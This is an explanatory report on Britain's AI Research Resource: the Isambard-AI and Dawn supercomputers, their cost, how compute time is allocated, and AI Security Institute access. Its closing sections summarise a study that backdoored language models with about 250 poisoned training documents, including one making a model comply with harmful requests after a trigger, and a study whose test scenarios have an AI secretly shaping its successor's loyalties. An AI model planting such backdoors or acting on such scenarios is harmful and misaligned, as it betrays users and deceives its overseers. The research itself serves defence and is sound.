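# The UK AI Research Resource: Isambard-AI, Dawn and public compute

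## What the AI Research Resource is and how its first machines were built

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the British government's set of supercomputers for artificial intelligence and the scheme that allocates time on them. Scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small companies can apply for free time. The first two machines were Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. The programme's current official page, the UK government's *AI Research Resource*, lists a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, in Dawn's place. The money came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose work passed in 2026 to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Alam (2025), of the Isambard team, noted that it reached Bristol through the public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and its Science and Technology Facilities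 Council. The universities operate the machines, and UKRI runs the open calls for time.

Compute is the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. Training a model means passing a very large body of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, to improve its outputs. Inference means using the trained model, for example to answer a question. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and GPUs, chips originally designed for computer graphics, can do thousands of these multiplications at once. UKRI awards time on the AIRR in GPU hours, each of which is the use of one GPU for one hour.

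### The gap in 2023 and the money to fill it

AIRR began as a recommendation in the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), by a panel under Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google. The panel found that in November 2022 Britain had 1.3% of the world's compute and no machine among the 25 fastest. Ghahramani wrote that public investment in AI compute was "seriously lagging". *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), the Bristol team's account of their machine, reports that the largest GPU systems in the country had a few hundred chips each, of an older generation. The panel wanted at least 3,000. It also wanted AIRR in place by summer 2023, a few months after it reported, but that took about two years longer.

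The spring Budget of March 2023 set out £100 million for AIRR, alongside a much larger general-purpose supercomputer that the government cancelled in 2024. On 1 November 2023, the opening day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, tripled the sum to £300 million. According to the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, £225 million of this was for Isambard-AI, which leaves £75 million for Dawn and everything else. In keeping with the summit's theme, Donelan presented the machines mainly as tools for studying the safety of advanced models, with priority access for the government's own Frontier AI Taskforce.

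Later accounts give other totals. In February 2025, a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, announced a contract with London Economics to evaluate the programme. It describes AIRR as a £250 million project but gives no breakdown. The lower figure does not appear to reflect a cut, since four months later the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) still referred to a "first £300 million phase". The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026) puts spending on the two clusters at about £350 million by 2030. The most likely explanation is that the totals include different amounts of the running costs, but the notice does not explain why its figure is £50 million below the £300 million one.

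### The two machines

Isambard-AI stands in a car park at the National Composites Centre, on a science park at the edge of Bristol. It has 5,448 GPUs, with 168 in a first phase that served as a test bed and 5,280 in the second. An Nvidia GH200 "superchip" joins each GPU to a conventional processor, so that data move between the two quickly and with little energy. The machine has 1,362 nodes, each with four superchips and 864 gigabytes of common memory, so a node can hold a large model without constantly moving pieces of it in and out. Every superchip has its own 200-gigabit-a-second network connection, which matters because the hundreds or thousands of GPUs running a big training job have to keep exchanging results.

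Space and power determined most of the design. Bristol had about 550 square metres and 5 megawatts, and DSIT wanted as many GPUs as that space and power could support. The builder, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), offered cabinets that hold 440 GPUs each, while the Nvidia rack that McIntosh-Smith and colleagues used for comparison held 32. Fans can't cool chips packed that tightly, so a mixture of water and coolant runs through the hardware in a closed loop. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* reports that cooling adds only about 6% to the electricity the computer uses, against 90 to 100% for older air-cooled supercomputers, and that all the power is renewable. If the site drew its full 5 megawatts all year, it would use about 44 gigawatt hours, or 0.9 kilowatt hours for each GPU hour.

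The whole of Isambard-AI sits in a modular data centre rather than a conventional building. The suppliers make the units, which resemble large shipping containers, elsewhere and join them together on site. On an older supercomputer, users log in through a command line and put jobs in a queue. Many AI researchers learned to work on commercial cloud services instead, and Bristol lets them log in to Isambard-AI through a web page with their university account and open an interactive notebook.

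Dawn has 1,024 Intel Data Centre GPU Max 1550s, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*. That is fewer than a fifth as many GPUs as Isambard-AI has. Dell supplied Dawn, working with StackHPC, a small British firm whose software was meant to let researchers use both sites together. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips, and code written for those usually needs adapting before it runs on Intel's, so researchers can't treat the two machines as one pool of 6,472 interchangeable GPUs.

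### What the capacity figures mean

The government measures AIRR in AI exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second, and "AI" means that the chip stores each number in few bits, typically 8. Scientific simulations generally need 64 bits because small rounding errors build up, while neural networks work with much less precise arithmetic. Isambard-AI is rated at 21 exaFLOPS at 8 bits and between 200 and 250 petaFLOPS (thousandths of an exaFLOPS) at 64 bits, roughly a hundredth as much. This difference is also why ministers could promise, in the same announcement, a machine 10 times faster than Britain's fastest and a thirtyfold increase in capacity. The tenfold figure refers to general speed and the thirtyfold figure to AI computing.

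The 21 exaFLOPS figure may also assume sparsity, a technique that lets Nvidia's recent GPUs skip half the multiplications in a model if two of every four of its internal numbers are zero. Chipmakers often quote the doubled speed. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues use about 4 petaFLOPS per GPU at 8 bits without stating whether that includes sparsity, but it is close to Nvidia's published rating for this GPU with sparsity, and the rating without it is about half. The ceiling for ordinary "dense" training, which is most training, is therefore probably nearer 10.5 exaFLOPS. Real jobs fall short of either figure because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

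GPU hours are a more reliable measure because they require no assumption about the type of arithmetic used. Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs can supply about 47.7 million GPU hours a year (5,448 × 8,760 hours). Dawn could add about 9 million hours on a different type of GPU.

Dividing £225 million by five years of full use gives 94p per GPU hour, which is probably too low because £225 million may not cover all the running costs. Under the grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, the funding covers hardware, software, installation, site works, and five years of utilities, security and staff. Yet McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the hardware, data centre and cooling plant alone at over £200 million, and the total at over £300 million including five or six years of electricity and staff. Both statements can be true only if the full grant is larger than the announced £225 million, or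 if some running costs turned out much lower than Bristol expected in 2024. The larger sum seems the safer basis for the estimate. The machine also won't be busy every hour; Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, a Bloomberg column, reports use of more than 90%.

| Total cost | Years of service | Share of hours in use | Cost per GPU hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| £225 million | 5 | 100% | £0.94 |
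| £300 million | 6 | 100% | £1.05 |
| £300 million | 5 | 100% | £1.26 |
| £300 million | 5 | 90% | £1.40 |

### How quickly the machines arrived

In early July 2023 the government asked supercomputer operators whether any could house a large AI machine within 12 months. The University of Bristol could, because it was already building a smaller conventional supercomputer, Isambard 3, and had a site with spare power. It offered 3,000 GPUs in mid-July. DSIT held its first call with the university on 18 August, asked for the largest machine that 5 megawatts would run, and announced the award on 13 September. HPE had the contract by mid-October. The data centre for the first phase arrived by truck on 11 March 2024, the crew assembled it in 24 hours, and on 26 March all 168 GPUs repeated their factory tests.

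Several choices made this speed possible. Planning permission took eight weeks at the science park, but would have taken at least six months in the city centre. Work on the site, the data centre and the computer went on in parallel. The power supply may have mattered more than either. A new grid connection can take several years, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026), and the next national supercomputer, in Edinburgh, can start in 2027 only because the university had already paid for its connection.

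The rest went more slowly, as a comparison of the promises with the outcomes shows.

| Step | Promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn fully operational | End of 2023 | About 400 of 1,024 GPUs in early access in July 2024; full size by July 2025 |
| Isambard-AI phase 1 operational | 31 March 2024 | Running factory tests on 26 March 2024; first users later that year |
| Isambard-AI phase 2 operational | 30 September 2024 | Launch in July 2025 |
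| Start of the five-year research phase | December 2024 | General users from August 2025 |

The promise for Dawn comes from UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, and those for Isambard-AI come from Bristol's grant terms. The figures for July 2024 and July 2025 come from the minister Narayan's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bristol's accounts differ on when researchers first gained access to phase 1. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected this in May or June 2024, but the university's later timeline gives late 2024. Early use was light. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) reports around 100,000 GPU hours used by almost 60 projects between January and June 2025, about 15% of what 168 GPUs could have supplied in that time.

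Isambard-AI was about ten months late against its grant, but it was still built quickly. Bristol gives three to five years as the usual time from funding to deployment for machines of this size, and Isambard-AI launched 23 months after DSIT's first call. (The university also advertises "under 18 months", but that covers only the building phase and isn't comparable with the three to five years.) ARCHER2, the general-purpose national supercomputer in Edinburgh, opened 18 months behind its own schedule. The original date for Isambard-AI seems to have been an ambition set in the weeks before a summit more than a plan that failed, and the grant terms allowed for delays outside Bristol's control.

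The National Audit Office estimates that a supercomputer needs replacing after around five years, so Isambard-AI's ten-month delay amounts to a sixth of a working life, and the chips age whether or not anyone is using them. The grant runs to December 2029. Unless UKRI takes up its option of an extra year, researchers will have had the full machine for under four and a half years instead of five. Dawn did worse. UKRI expected it to be complete within two months, but eight months later less than half of it was available. Praise for AIRR's pace therefore tends to be about Isambard-AI in Bristol.

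Isambard-AI is falling in the supercomputer rankings as it ages. The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by speed on a standard 64-bit test, and the Green500 ranks them by calculations per unit of energy. Isambard-AI's small first phase came second on the Green500 in May 2024. In November 2025 the full machine was fourth on the Green500 and 11th on the TOP500. A year later it was 15th on the TOP500, just below Lux, a new American government machine that entered the list at 14th (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), a ministerial answer from February, described Isambard-AI as one of the world's top 10 public supercomputers, which fits the 11th place only if private machines are excluded. Its fall of four places in a year is gentle compared with ARCHER2's fall from 22nd to 88th since 2021. But operators enter the TOP500 voluntarily,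 and a 64-bit test is a poor guide to a machine built for 8-bit work, so the rankings are weak evidence of where Britain stands in AI compute.

### Whether the machine is "sovereign"

The University of Bristol and the government both call Isambard-AI "sovereign", meaning roughly that Britain controls it and no other state can take it away. The idea gained force in June 2026, when the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models, one of which British firms had begun to build on. The university's *UK Sovereign AI* argued afterwards that anyone who rents AI from abroad leaves the "off switch" in someone else's hands.

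The obvious objection to calling Isambard-AI sovereign is that it consists of American chips in an American company's cabinets. A government that can withdraw a model can also restrict exports of the hardware. Olson grants that it is easy to be cynical about this, but answers that sovereignty is a matter of degree, because Nvidia itself depends on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips, and TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands for its equipment. That is true, but it helps Britain less than it seems to, because Taiwan and the Netherlands each supply something that others cannot easily do without. Britain's nearest equivalent in this machine is Arm, the Cambridge company that designed the cores of the conventional processors, but the GPUs do most of the computing.

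Bristol bases its case for sovereignty on software. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* describes a system that uses open-source programs and open standards wherever possible, so that a future machine could use another maker's chips without a complete rebuild. The university has also published parts of the system, including its secure login tools, for others to reuse. The open design protects Britain against dependence on a single supplier, but it does not create a British one.

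Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, replied to Olson about the machine's size. Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at one data centre in Tennessee, about 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has. "You can still build something that's good enough," he told her. Olson gives the example of a bank that wants summaries of its internal reports and doesn't need a model that can do advanced mathematics. One company, Cosine, is using Isambard-AI to train a model that banks and other regulated firms could run on their own servers. McIntosh-Smith's argument is reasonable, but it doesn't address the objection about chips.

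Britain controls Isambard-AI, in Bristol. British officials decide who uses it and for what, and a foreign company cannot withdraw it overnight as it can a rented model. That control lasts about as long as the hardware. Makers tend to stop supporting old systems after about five years, and the replacement will again need foreign chips.

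## How computing time is allocated, who uses it and what it has produced

Most people who want time on the AIRR apply to UKRI through an access route, which is a standing or one-off call with its own limits. Two routes stay open all year. Gateway is for people who are new to AI supercomputers or want to test their code before asking for more time. Rapid Access is for small and medium-sized firms developing an AI product that isn't yet on the market. The larger routes open only briefly. Innovator took applications for ten weeks in the winter of 2025–26, and AI Open Access took them for about six weeks the following summer.

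### From application to login

Gateway is the simplest example. Under the rules in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the project lead must have a contract with an eligible organisation that lasts longer than the project. The lead fills in a form on the AIRRPortal, the programme's application website, and uploads answers to a set of assessment questions. Only those answers are scored. A link to an outside web page makes an application ineligible.

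A member of a joint team from UKRI and the sponsoring department then gives the application a "light touch" review. The reviewer checks whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce, and whether it supports the government's industrial strategy or another policy priority. The team sorts applications into three tiers and allocates the available hours every two weeks. It starts with the top tier, gives priority to newcomers to AIRR, and draws lots when there aren't enough hours for everyone. Middle-tier applications may also get hours through a draw. Successful applicants can expect to log in about a month after applying, and unsuccessful ones have to apply again.

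There is a good case for drawing lots for time on a national supercomputer. Reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but they are much less reliable at ranking two strong ones, so drawing lots between strong proposals loses little and saves time. McIntosh-Smith told Olson that assessors rank proposals "by quality" and check them against government priorities, which is roughly right but leaves out the draw.

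Successful applicants receive GPU hours but no money for salaries, so a laboratory needs to have staff already to make use of an award. The team has three months to use the hours and can't postpone the start after the award. These rules are sensible because idle GPU hours can't be saved for later, but they are hard on beginners. A team that spends its first month getting its software to run must keep about seven GPUs busy for the other two months, instead of about five for all three. Teams that have used more than 90% of their hours can ask once for half as much again.

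Companies must also contribute their own money. Under subsidy rules, AIRR time can cover at most 70% of the cost of a small firm's feasibility study or industrial research. The limit falls to 45% for experimental development, which is closer to the market, or 25% for a large firm. At £1.40 per GPU hour, roughly what Isambard-AI costs to provide, a full Gateway award is worth £14,000. A small firm using the full award would have to spend at least £6,000 of its own money on a feasibility study, or about £17,000 on experimental development. UKRI may value the hours differently, which would change these sums in proportion.

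### The larger routes and what an award amounts to

Larger awards get more scrutiny. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* for the AI for Science call promised a review by two independent experts. Under its *AIRR compute opportunity* for AI Open Access, UKRI had applicants review each other. Each applicant scored up to five other applications, and UKRI rejected anyone who missed the reviewing deadline. It split reviewers into pools so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a competitor. This system helps when demand is high because the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. But applicants may be poor judges of work outside their field, such as a fusion researcher scoring a cancer model.

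| Route | GPU hours per project | Time to use them | Status in late 2026 | Equivalent in GPUs running without pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Open | Up to 5 |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Open | Up to 9 |
| Innovator | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | Closed January 2026 | 11–34 |
| AI for Science | 200,000–1 million | 6 months | Closed by summer 2026 | 46–228 |
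| AI Open Access | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Closed July 2026 | 6–320 |
| Cloud access call | – | – | Opened July 2026, no longer listed | – |
| Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million | – | For companies the fund supports | Up to 228 over 6 months |

The application routes have changed quickly. By summer 2026, Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* no longer listed Innovator or AI for Science, and AI Open Access covered their subjects instead. The UK government added the cloud call on 17 July 2026, the day it closed AI Open Access. Its current programme page lists only Gateway and Rapid Access, so a university team that needs more than 10,000 hours has no open route.

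The last column of the table converts each award into a share of the machine. Six months contain about 4,380 hours, so 1 million GPU hours is equivalent to 228 GPUs running continuously, or 4% of Isambard-AI. About 24 such awards at once would fill it. A full Gateway award is equivalent to between four and five GPUs, slightly more than one node. Teams don't use their time this evenly. A team with a million hours might use 1,000 GPUs for six weeks to train one model.

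### Steering time towards national priorities

The preference for large projects in chosen fields comes from DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), which announced a "refreshed allocation model". DSIT complained that Britain's public supercomputers had been run more to keep them busy than to get results. It wanted "big bets over small wins" and "inclusivity, but not equality", meaning that anyone may apply but UKRI won't spread the time thinly. It also wanted faster decisions and the power to redirect the machines in an emergency, which is why UKRI can pause projects awarded time under the larger calls.

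The allocation model has one track for general use and another for "mission-driven" science in fields such as fusion, materials and medical research. DSIT also guaranteed time to two government bodies: the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI, and Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund for British AI companies. Each decides how to use its share.

Some models need hundreds of GPUs working together, so they can only be trained if computing time is concentrated in large awards. UKRI could divide a million GPU hours into 100 full Gateway awards and get 100 useful experiments, but none of the teams could train a large model. AI for Science had a budget of 8 million GPU hours, about a third of what Isambard-AI can supply in six months and enough for eight to 40 projects.

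The drawback of choosing priority fields is that officials have to guess where AI will matter. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reported that the consultancy Technopolis had measured the growth in references to AI in each academic field over five years. References grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200%, but these are not among the priority fields for large awards. This suggests that demand is spreading beyond the priority fields. It doesn't show that the government chose badly, because the arts and humanities probably started from a low base and research can mention AI without needing a supercomputer.

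Someone has to choose between fields when a single award takes 4% of the machine. The case for directing time to particular fields is weaker at Gateway, where the awards are tiny and newcomers can't yet know what their work will be useful for. UKRI still scores their applications on how well they fit government policy, but it could drop that test with little loss.

### Who uses the machines

By July 2026, more than 4,000 people had used Isambard-AI for about 1,000 projects, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Olson reports that about three quarters of the time goes to academic research and a quarter to companies, mostly small and medium-sized ones.

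The projects vary widely in size. A Manchester team took two days on eight GPUs, or fewer than 400 GPU hours, to retrain a weather model to map air pollution across Britain. Another group, from Manchester and University College London (UCL), used 50,000 GPU hours to build more than 600 financial forecasting models, which outperformed general-purpose models on financial data. A team at UCL has used over half a million GPU hours on language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish.

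Sovereign AI accounts for some of the largest awards to companies. It works like a venture capital fund, buying shares in start-ups and offering them quick visas and help with government procurement. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* names six companies in the first group to receive computing time: Prima Mente, Doubleword, Cosine, Cursive, Odyssey and Twig. If each used a million hours within a year, together they would take about an eighth of Isambard-AI's computing time for that year, or half of the time that goes to companies.

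Prima Mente studies dementia, the leading cause of death in Britain. Doctors have generally been able to analyse brain tissue only after a patient has died. But brain cells shed fragments into the bloodstream. Prima Mente, working with Imperial College London and 20 NHS trusts, compares those fragments with post-mortem brain tissue and uses the results to train models that can infer from a blood sample what is happening in a living brain. The company believes that Alzheimer's disease has about 25 subgroups, each of which may need its own treatment, and its second model, Pleiades 2, is meant to tell them apart. An important reason for using a British public machine was that the patient data was sensitive.

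The University of Bristol describes Pleiades 2 as a model with 100 billion parameters (internal numbers), trained on 80 trillion tokens (small pieces of data), with an award of 1 million GPU hours. That award would be too small to train an ordinary dense model, which uses all its parameters for each token, at that scale. Training usually takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, or 48 trillion trillion in total here. A million GPU hours on Isambard-AI would supply about 7 trillion trillion, even if every chip ran at its full speed for dense calculations throughout. The most likely explanations are that Pleiades 2 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, or that 80 trillion is the size of the whole data collection and the company trained on a fraction of it. It may also have used other computers.

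The medical results also need careful reading. The university says the first model, Pleiades 1, "can already diagnose Alzheimer's from a simple blood test", but it gives no error rates and credits Isambard-AI with training only the second model. Olson writes more cautiously that such a model "could" detect the disease. She also appears to count the project as academic work by Imperial, although its computing time came through a fund for companies, so the division between the academic three quarters and the commercial quarter is less clear than it seems.

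### What the first evaluation found

In November 2026 the government published London Economics' evaluation of AIRR. It covers the building of the machines and their first phase of operation, and probably stops around the start of 2026, since it uses the November 2025 supercomputer rankings. London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". It counted 414 projects from 43 universities, which were the heaviest users. In its survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits of AIRR outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access, and about two fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. Salmon, who reported these findings, does not say how many users responded.

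The first survey answer is weak evidence because users were comparing a free supercomputer with the trouble of applying for it, and almost anyone who got time would say it was worth the trouble. Users aren't well placed to judge whether the supercomputer was worth the public money. The two-fifths figure is more informative, but "innovation" can cover anything from a medical test to a modest improvement in some code, and people who want more free computing time have a reason to answer generously.

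It is also hard to know what would have happened without AIRR. Olson reports that in another survey, from May 2026, 87% of Isambard-AI's users were doing work they couldn't have done without free access. That is plausible for the largest projects, but a researcher without AIRR might still have run a smaller version of the project, or run it a year later. Technopolis found that almost half of the users it surveyed had access to local or private clusters, and its survey probably over-represented people who already used national machines.

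UKRI could get much better evidence of what AIRR time adds from its own lotteries than from asking winners whether they are satisfied. Winners and losers of a draw come from the same tier, so they should be equally good on average. If UKRI compared both groups' papers, products and later funding over a few years, the difference would be a fair estimate of the effect of AIRR time. Some losers would reapply and win, which would make the effect harder to measure, and UKRI would need enough draws to get a clear answer.

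A companion report's central estimate is that Britain's public investments in AI compute return £6 to the economy for every £1 spent. The figure covers these investments in general and does not measure what Isambard-AI and Dawn have achieved. Most of the £6 must be a forecast, because general users had been on the full Bristol machine for little more than a year when the report came out, and the government has yet to spend much of the money it has promised up to 2030.

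Such figures depend heavily on their assumptions. One example is *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (2026), London Economics' study of an older machine in Edinburgh. According to Sim, in *UK's Supercomputer Delivers £8 to Economy for Every £1 Spent*, the estimated benefits were more than £4.2 billion over five years, or £8.30 for each £1 of public money. Academic research accounted for £3.7 billion of that. The remaining £500 million or so roughly equals the costs of £100 million for the machine and £400 million in research funding, so the result depends almost entirely on how the economists valued academic research. Economists commonly do this by applying a rate of return from earlier studies, without tracing what each project led to.

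If the AI estimate works in a similar way, it reflects the value of research in general more than the value of AI supercomputers. The spending would break even if only a sixth of the forecast benefits appeared. But the government could have spent the same money on research grants or on renting commercial cloud services, and the same methods might also show a return of several pounds for each pound spent on those.

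### Was there enough capacity?

London Economics concluded that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand in the period it studied. The University of Bristol says that every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, and the machine is more than 90% full, with a small buffer to keep queues short. Olson reports that, for some projects, applicants have asked for ten times the time available.

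Differences in timing probably explain most of the conflict. Until August 2025, Bristol offered general users only its lightly used test machine, and after that teams needed months to win awards and get large jobs running. Sovereign AI's awards then added new demand, and London Economics itself ended by warning that demand was starting "to already appear constrained by system capacity".

The two sides also measure different things. A call is oversubscribed when applicants request more hours than UKRI has set aside for it, which can happen while GPUs stand idle. Applicants pay nothing for the hours and have little reason to ask for fewer than they might need, so requests for ten times the available hours do not show that Britain needs ten times the computing capacity. The 90% figure is better evidence that the machine is now close to full, although by DSIT's own argument heavy use does not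 prove that the work is useful.

### Whether users should pay

Economists usually advise charging for a free service that has more applicants than it can serve. A price would make teams think about how many hours they need, and it would show which projects their backers value enough to fund. It would also raise money, since companies' quarter of Isambard-AI is worth around £15 million a year at cost. A full Sovereign AI award is worth about £1.4 million on the same basis, a large gift to a start-up with private investors.

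Olson asked McIntosh-Smith why his centre doesn't charge, and he answered that some socially valuable projects would lose out if it did. This is convincing for universities. Much of their research money comes from the government, so a fee would mostly move public funds from one budget to another, and it would favour teams that already have large grants over newcomers. A project on rare diseases or minority languages may also be very valuable to the public but have no customer.

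The argument is much weaker for companies, which keep the profits if their products succeed. Subsidy rules already require them to fund part of each project, and where Sovereign AI buys shares, the public gets some of the gain. But Callosum was the fund's first equity investment, and the six companies named for computing time were a separate group. UKRI could keep small trial awards free for everyone and charge firms for larger ones, perhaps with payment due only once a product is earning money.

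## Computing time for the AI Security Institute and safety research

The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't have to compete in UKRI's calls for time on the AIRR. In 2023, before either machine was running, the UK government promised "priority access" to the Frontier AI Taskforce, from which AISI grew, for work on dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. The University of Bristol's grant for Isambard-AI names the Taskforce as a user, and its purposes include research that "informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". DSIT's 2025 guarantee is stronger because it gives AISI "dedicated" access, which means that some capacity is set aside, whereas priority normally means a better place in the queue. The dedicated access is for testing models, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and analysing the risks of the most advanced AI.

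Neither DSIT nor AISI appears to have published how much capacity that is, and no freedom-of-information release seems to give the figure. On its website, AISI advertises priority access to over £1.5 billion of compute in the AIRR and the exascale programme, whose original machine the government cancelled in 2024. That must be the price of whole programmes, because at £1.40 per GPU hour it would pay for everything Isambard-AI can supply for more than 20 years. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked how the government was strengthening AISI's capacity and resources, and Baroness Lloyd replied with a list of its international partnerships. A month later an MP asked Narayan about the total capacity of the two machines.

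The missing number matters because Isambard-AI is nearly full, so holding time for AISI leaves less for other teams. One per cent of the machine is about 477,000 GPU hours a year, which cost roughly £670,000 to provide. With 1%, AISI could run about two studies a year on the scale of the poisoning study described below. With 10%, it would receive time worth £6.7 million, on top of its £66 million budget. Outsiders can't tell which share is closer to the truth, or whether ministers have kept their promise. AISI may have good security reasons to hide what it runs, but publishing an annual total would reveal very little.

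### What public GPUs can and can't do

AISI became known for testing companies' models before release, which probably uses little of the AIRR. Companies don't share the weights, or parameters, of their closed models, so AISI can't copy these models to Bristol. It generally has to query them over a connection that the company provides, so most of the computation would run on the company's computers even if the UK had more public GPUs.

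Access to closed models can also disappear for political reasons. Meese (2026), in the Norwegian news report *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia*, writes that President Trump had barred American AI companies from testing their models at AISI and allowed it again only in mid-October 2026.

With its own GPUs, AISI can do experiments that a company wouldn't normally let outsiders do on a closed model. It can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and study its inner workings or try to strip out its safeguards. It can also train a model from scratch and choose every document that goes into it, which is necessary for answering some questions about cause and effect. For example, to find out whether a certain kind of text makes models behave badly, researchers have to train models that are alike in everything except that text. They only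 have enough computing power to do this with models much smaller than the commercial ones.

Two studies that the University of Bristol credits to Isambard-AI are of this kind.

### How many documents it takes to poison a model

AI companies train their models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could plant documents there that give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the kind used in this study.

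Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training text. Each poisoned document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that a model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

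To check for the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the output, which measures how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 means that the text has visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents the rise was over 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data, but poisoning them took no more documents. Larger training sets therefore make defence harder, because they give an attacker more places to plant documents and don't dilute the effect of those that get in.

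In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues taught one model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned (gave extra training to) a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results don't show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot. Writing gibberish is simple to learn, and a more useful attack may take more documents. The team didn't test whether their backdoors survive the safety training companies do before release, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the German one. Commercial models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters.

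The rule of thumb applied to Pleiades 2 also gives the cost of the largest training run here:

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2.0 × 10²² calculations

The speed achieved in the Geodesic study described below can be used to convert this into GPU hours. A run of 2.3 × 10²² calculations in that study took about 20,000 GPU hours on Nvidia's H100, and the GPU in Isambard-AI's superchips is a version of the H100. At the same rate, one 13-billion-parameter run would take about 18,000 GPU hours, and all 72 runs would take about 220,000.

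| Job | GPU hours | Access route |
|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter run | About 5,000 | Gateway |
| One 13-billion-parameter run | About 18,000 | Rapid Access, but only for small and medium-sized firms |
| All 72 runs | About 220,000 | AI Open Access or AI for Science, both closed |

A university team that wanted to repeat a single 13-billion-parameter run would have had trouble getting computing time even while the big calls were open. The run is too large for Gateway, even with the one extension UKRI allows, and well below the 50,000-hour minimum for AI Open Access. The whole study would occupy all of Isambard-AI for less than two days.

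Isambard-AI may not have run most of these experiments. The University of Bristol presents the result as one of the machine's successes. Souly and colleagues thank the Isambard-AI team but don't say which experiments ran there, and they credit Baskerville, a machine in Birmingham, with the German experiments. Javier Rando, who was at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, carried out the 72 main runs with advice from two Anthropic researchers, so Anthropic may have supplied the computers for those runs.

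### How stories about AI shape a model

Geodesic Research, an AI safety group in Cambridge, ran the other study. Its researchers thank the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing for access to the machine, so there is less doubt that they used it. They studied whether a model trained on many stories about deceitful, power-hungry AI behaves like the AI in those stories once it is told that it is an AI.

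*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The versions differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents (news stories, research papers and fiction written by other models), which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

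Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends against the wishes of the people in charge. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's values instead of the developers'. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team held back the other 1,503, taken from textbooks, to see whether the effect would carry over.

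| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, questions covered by the documents | Misaligned answers, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to the held-back questions and lasted through post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the team then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version.

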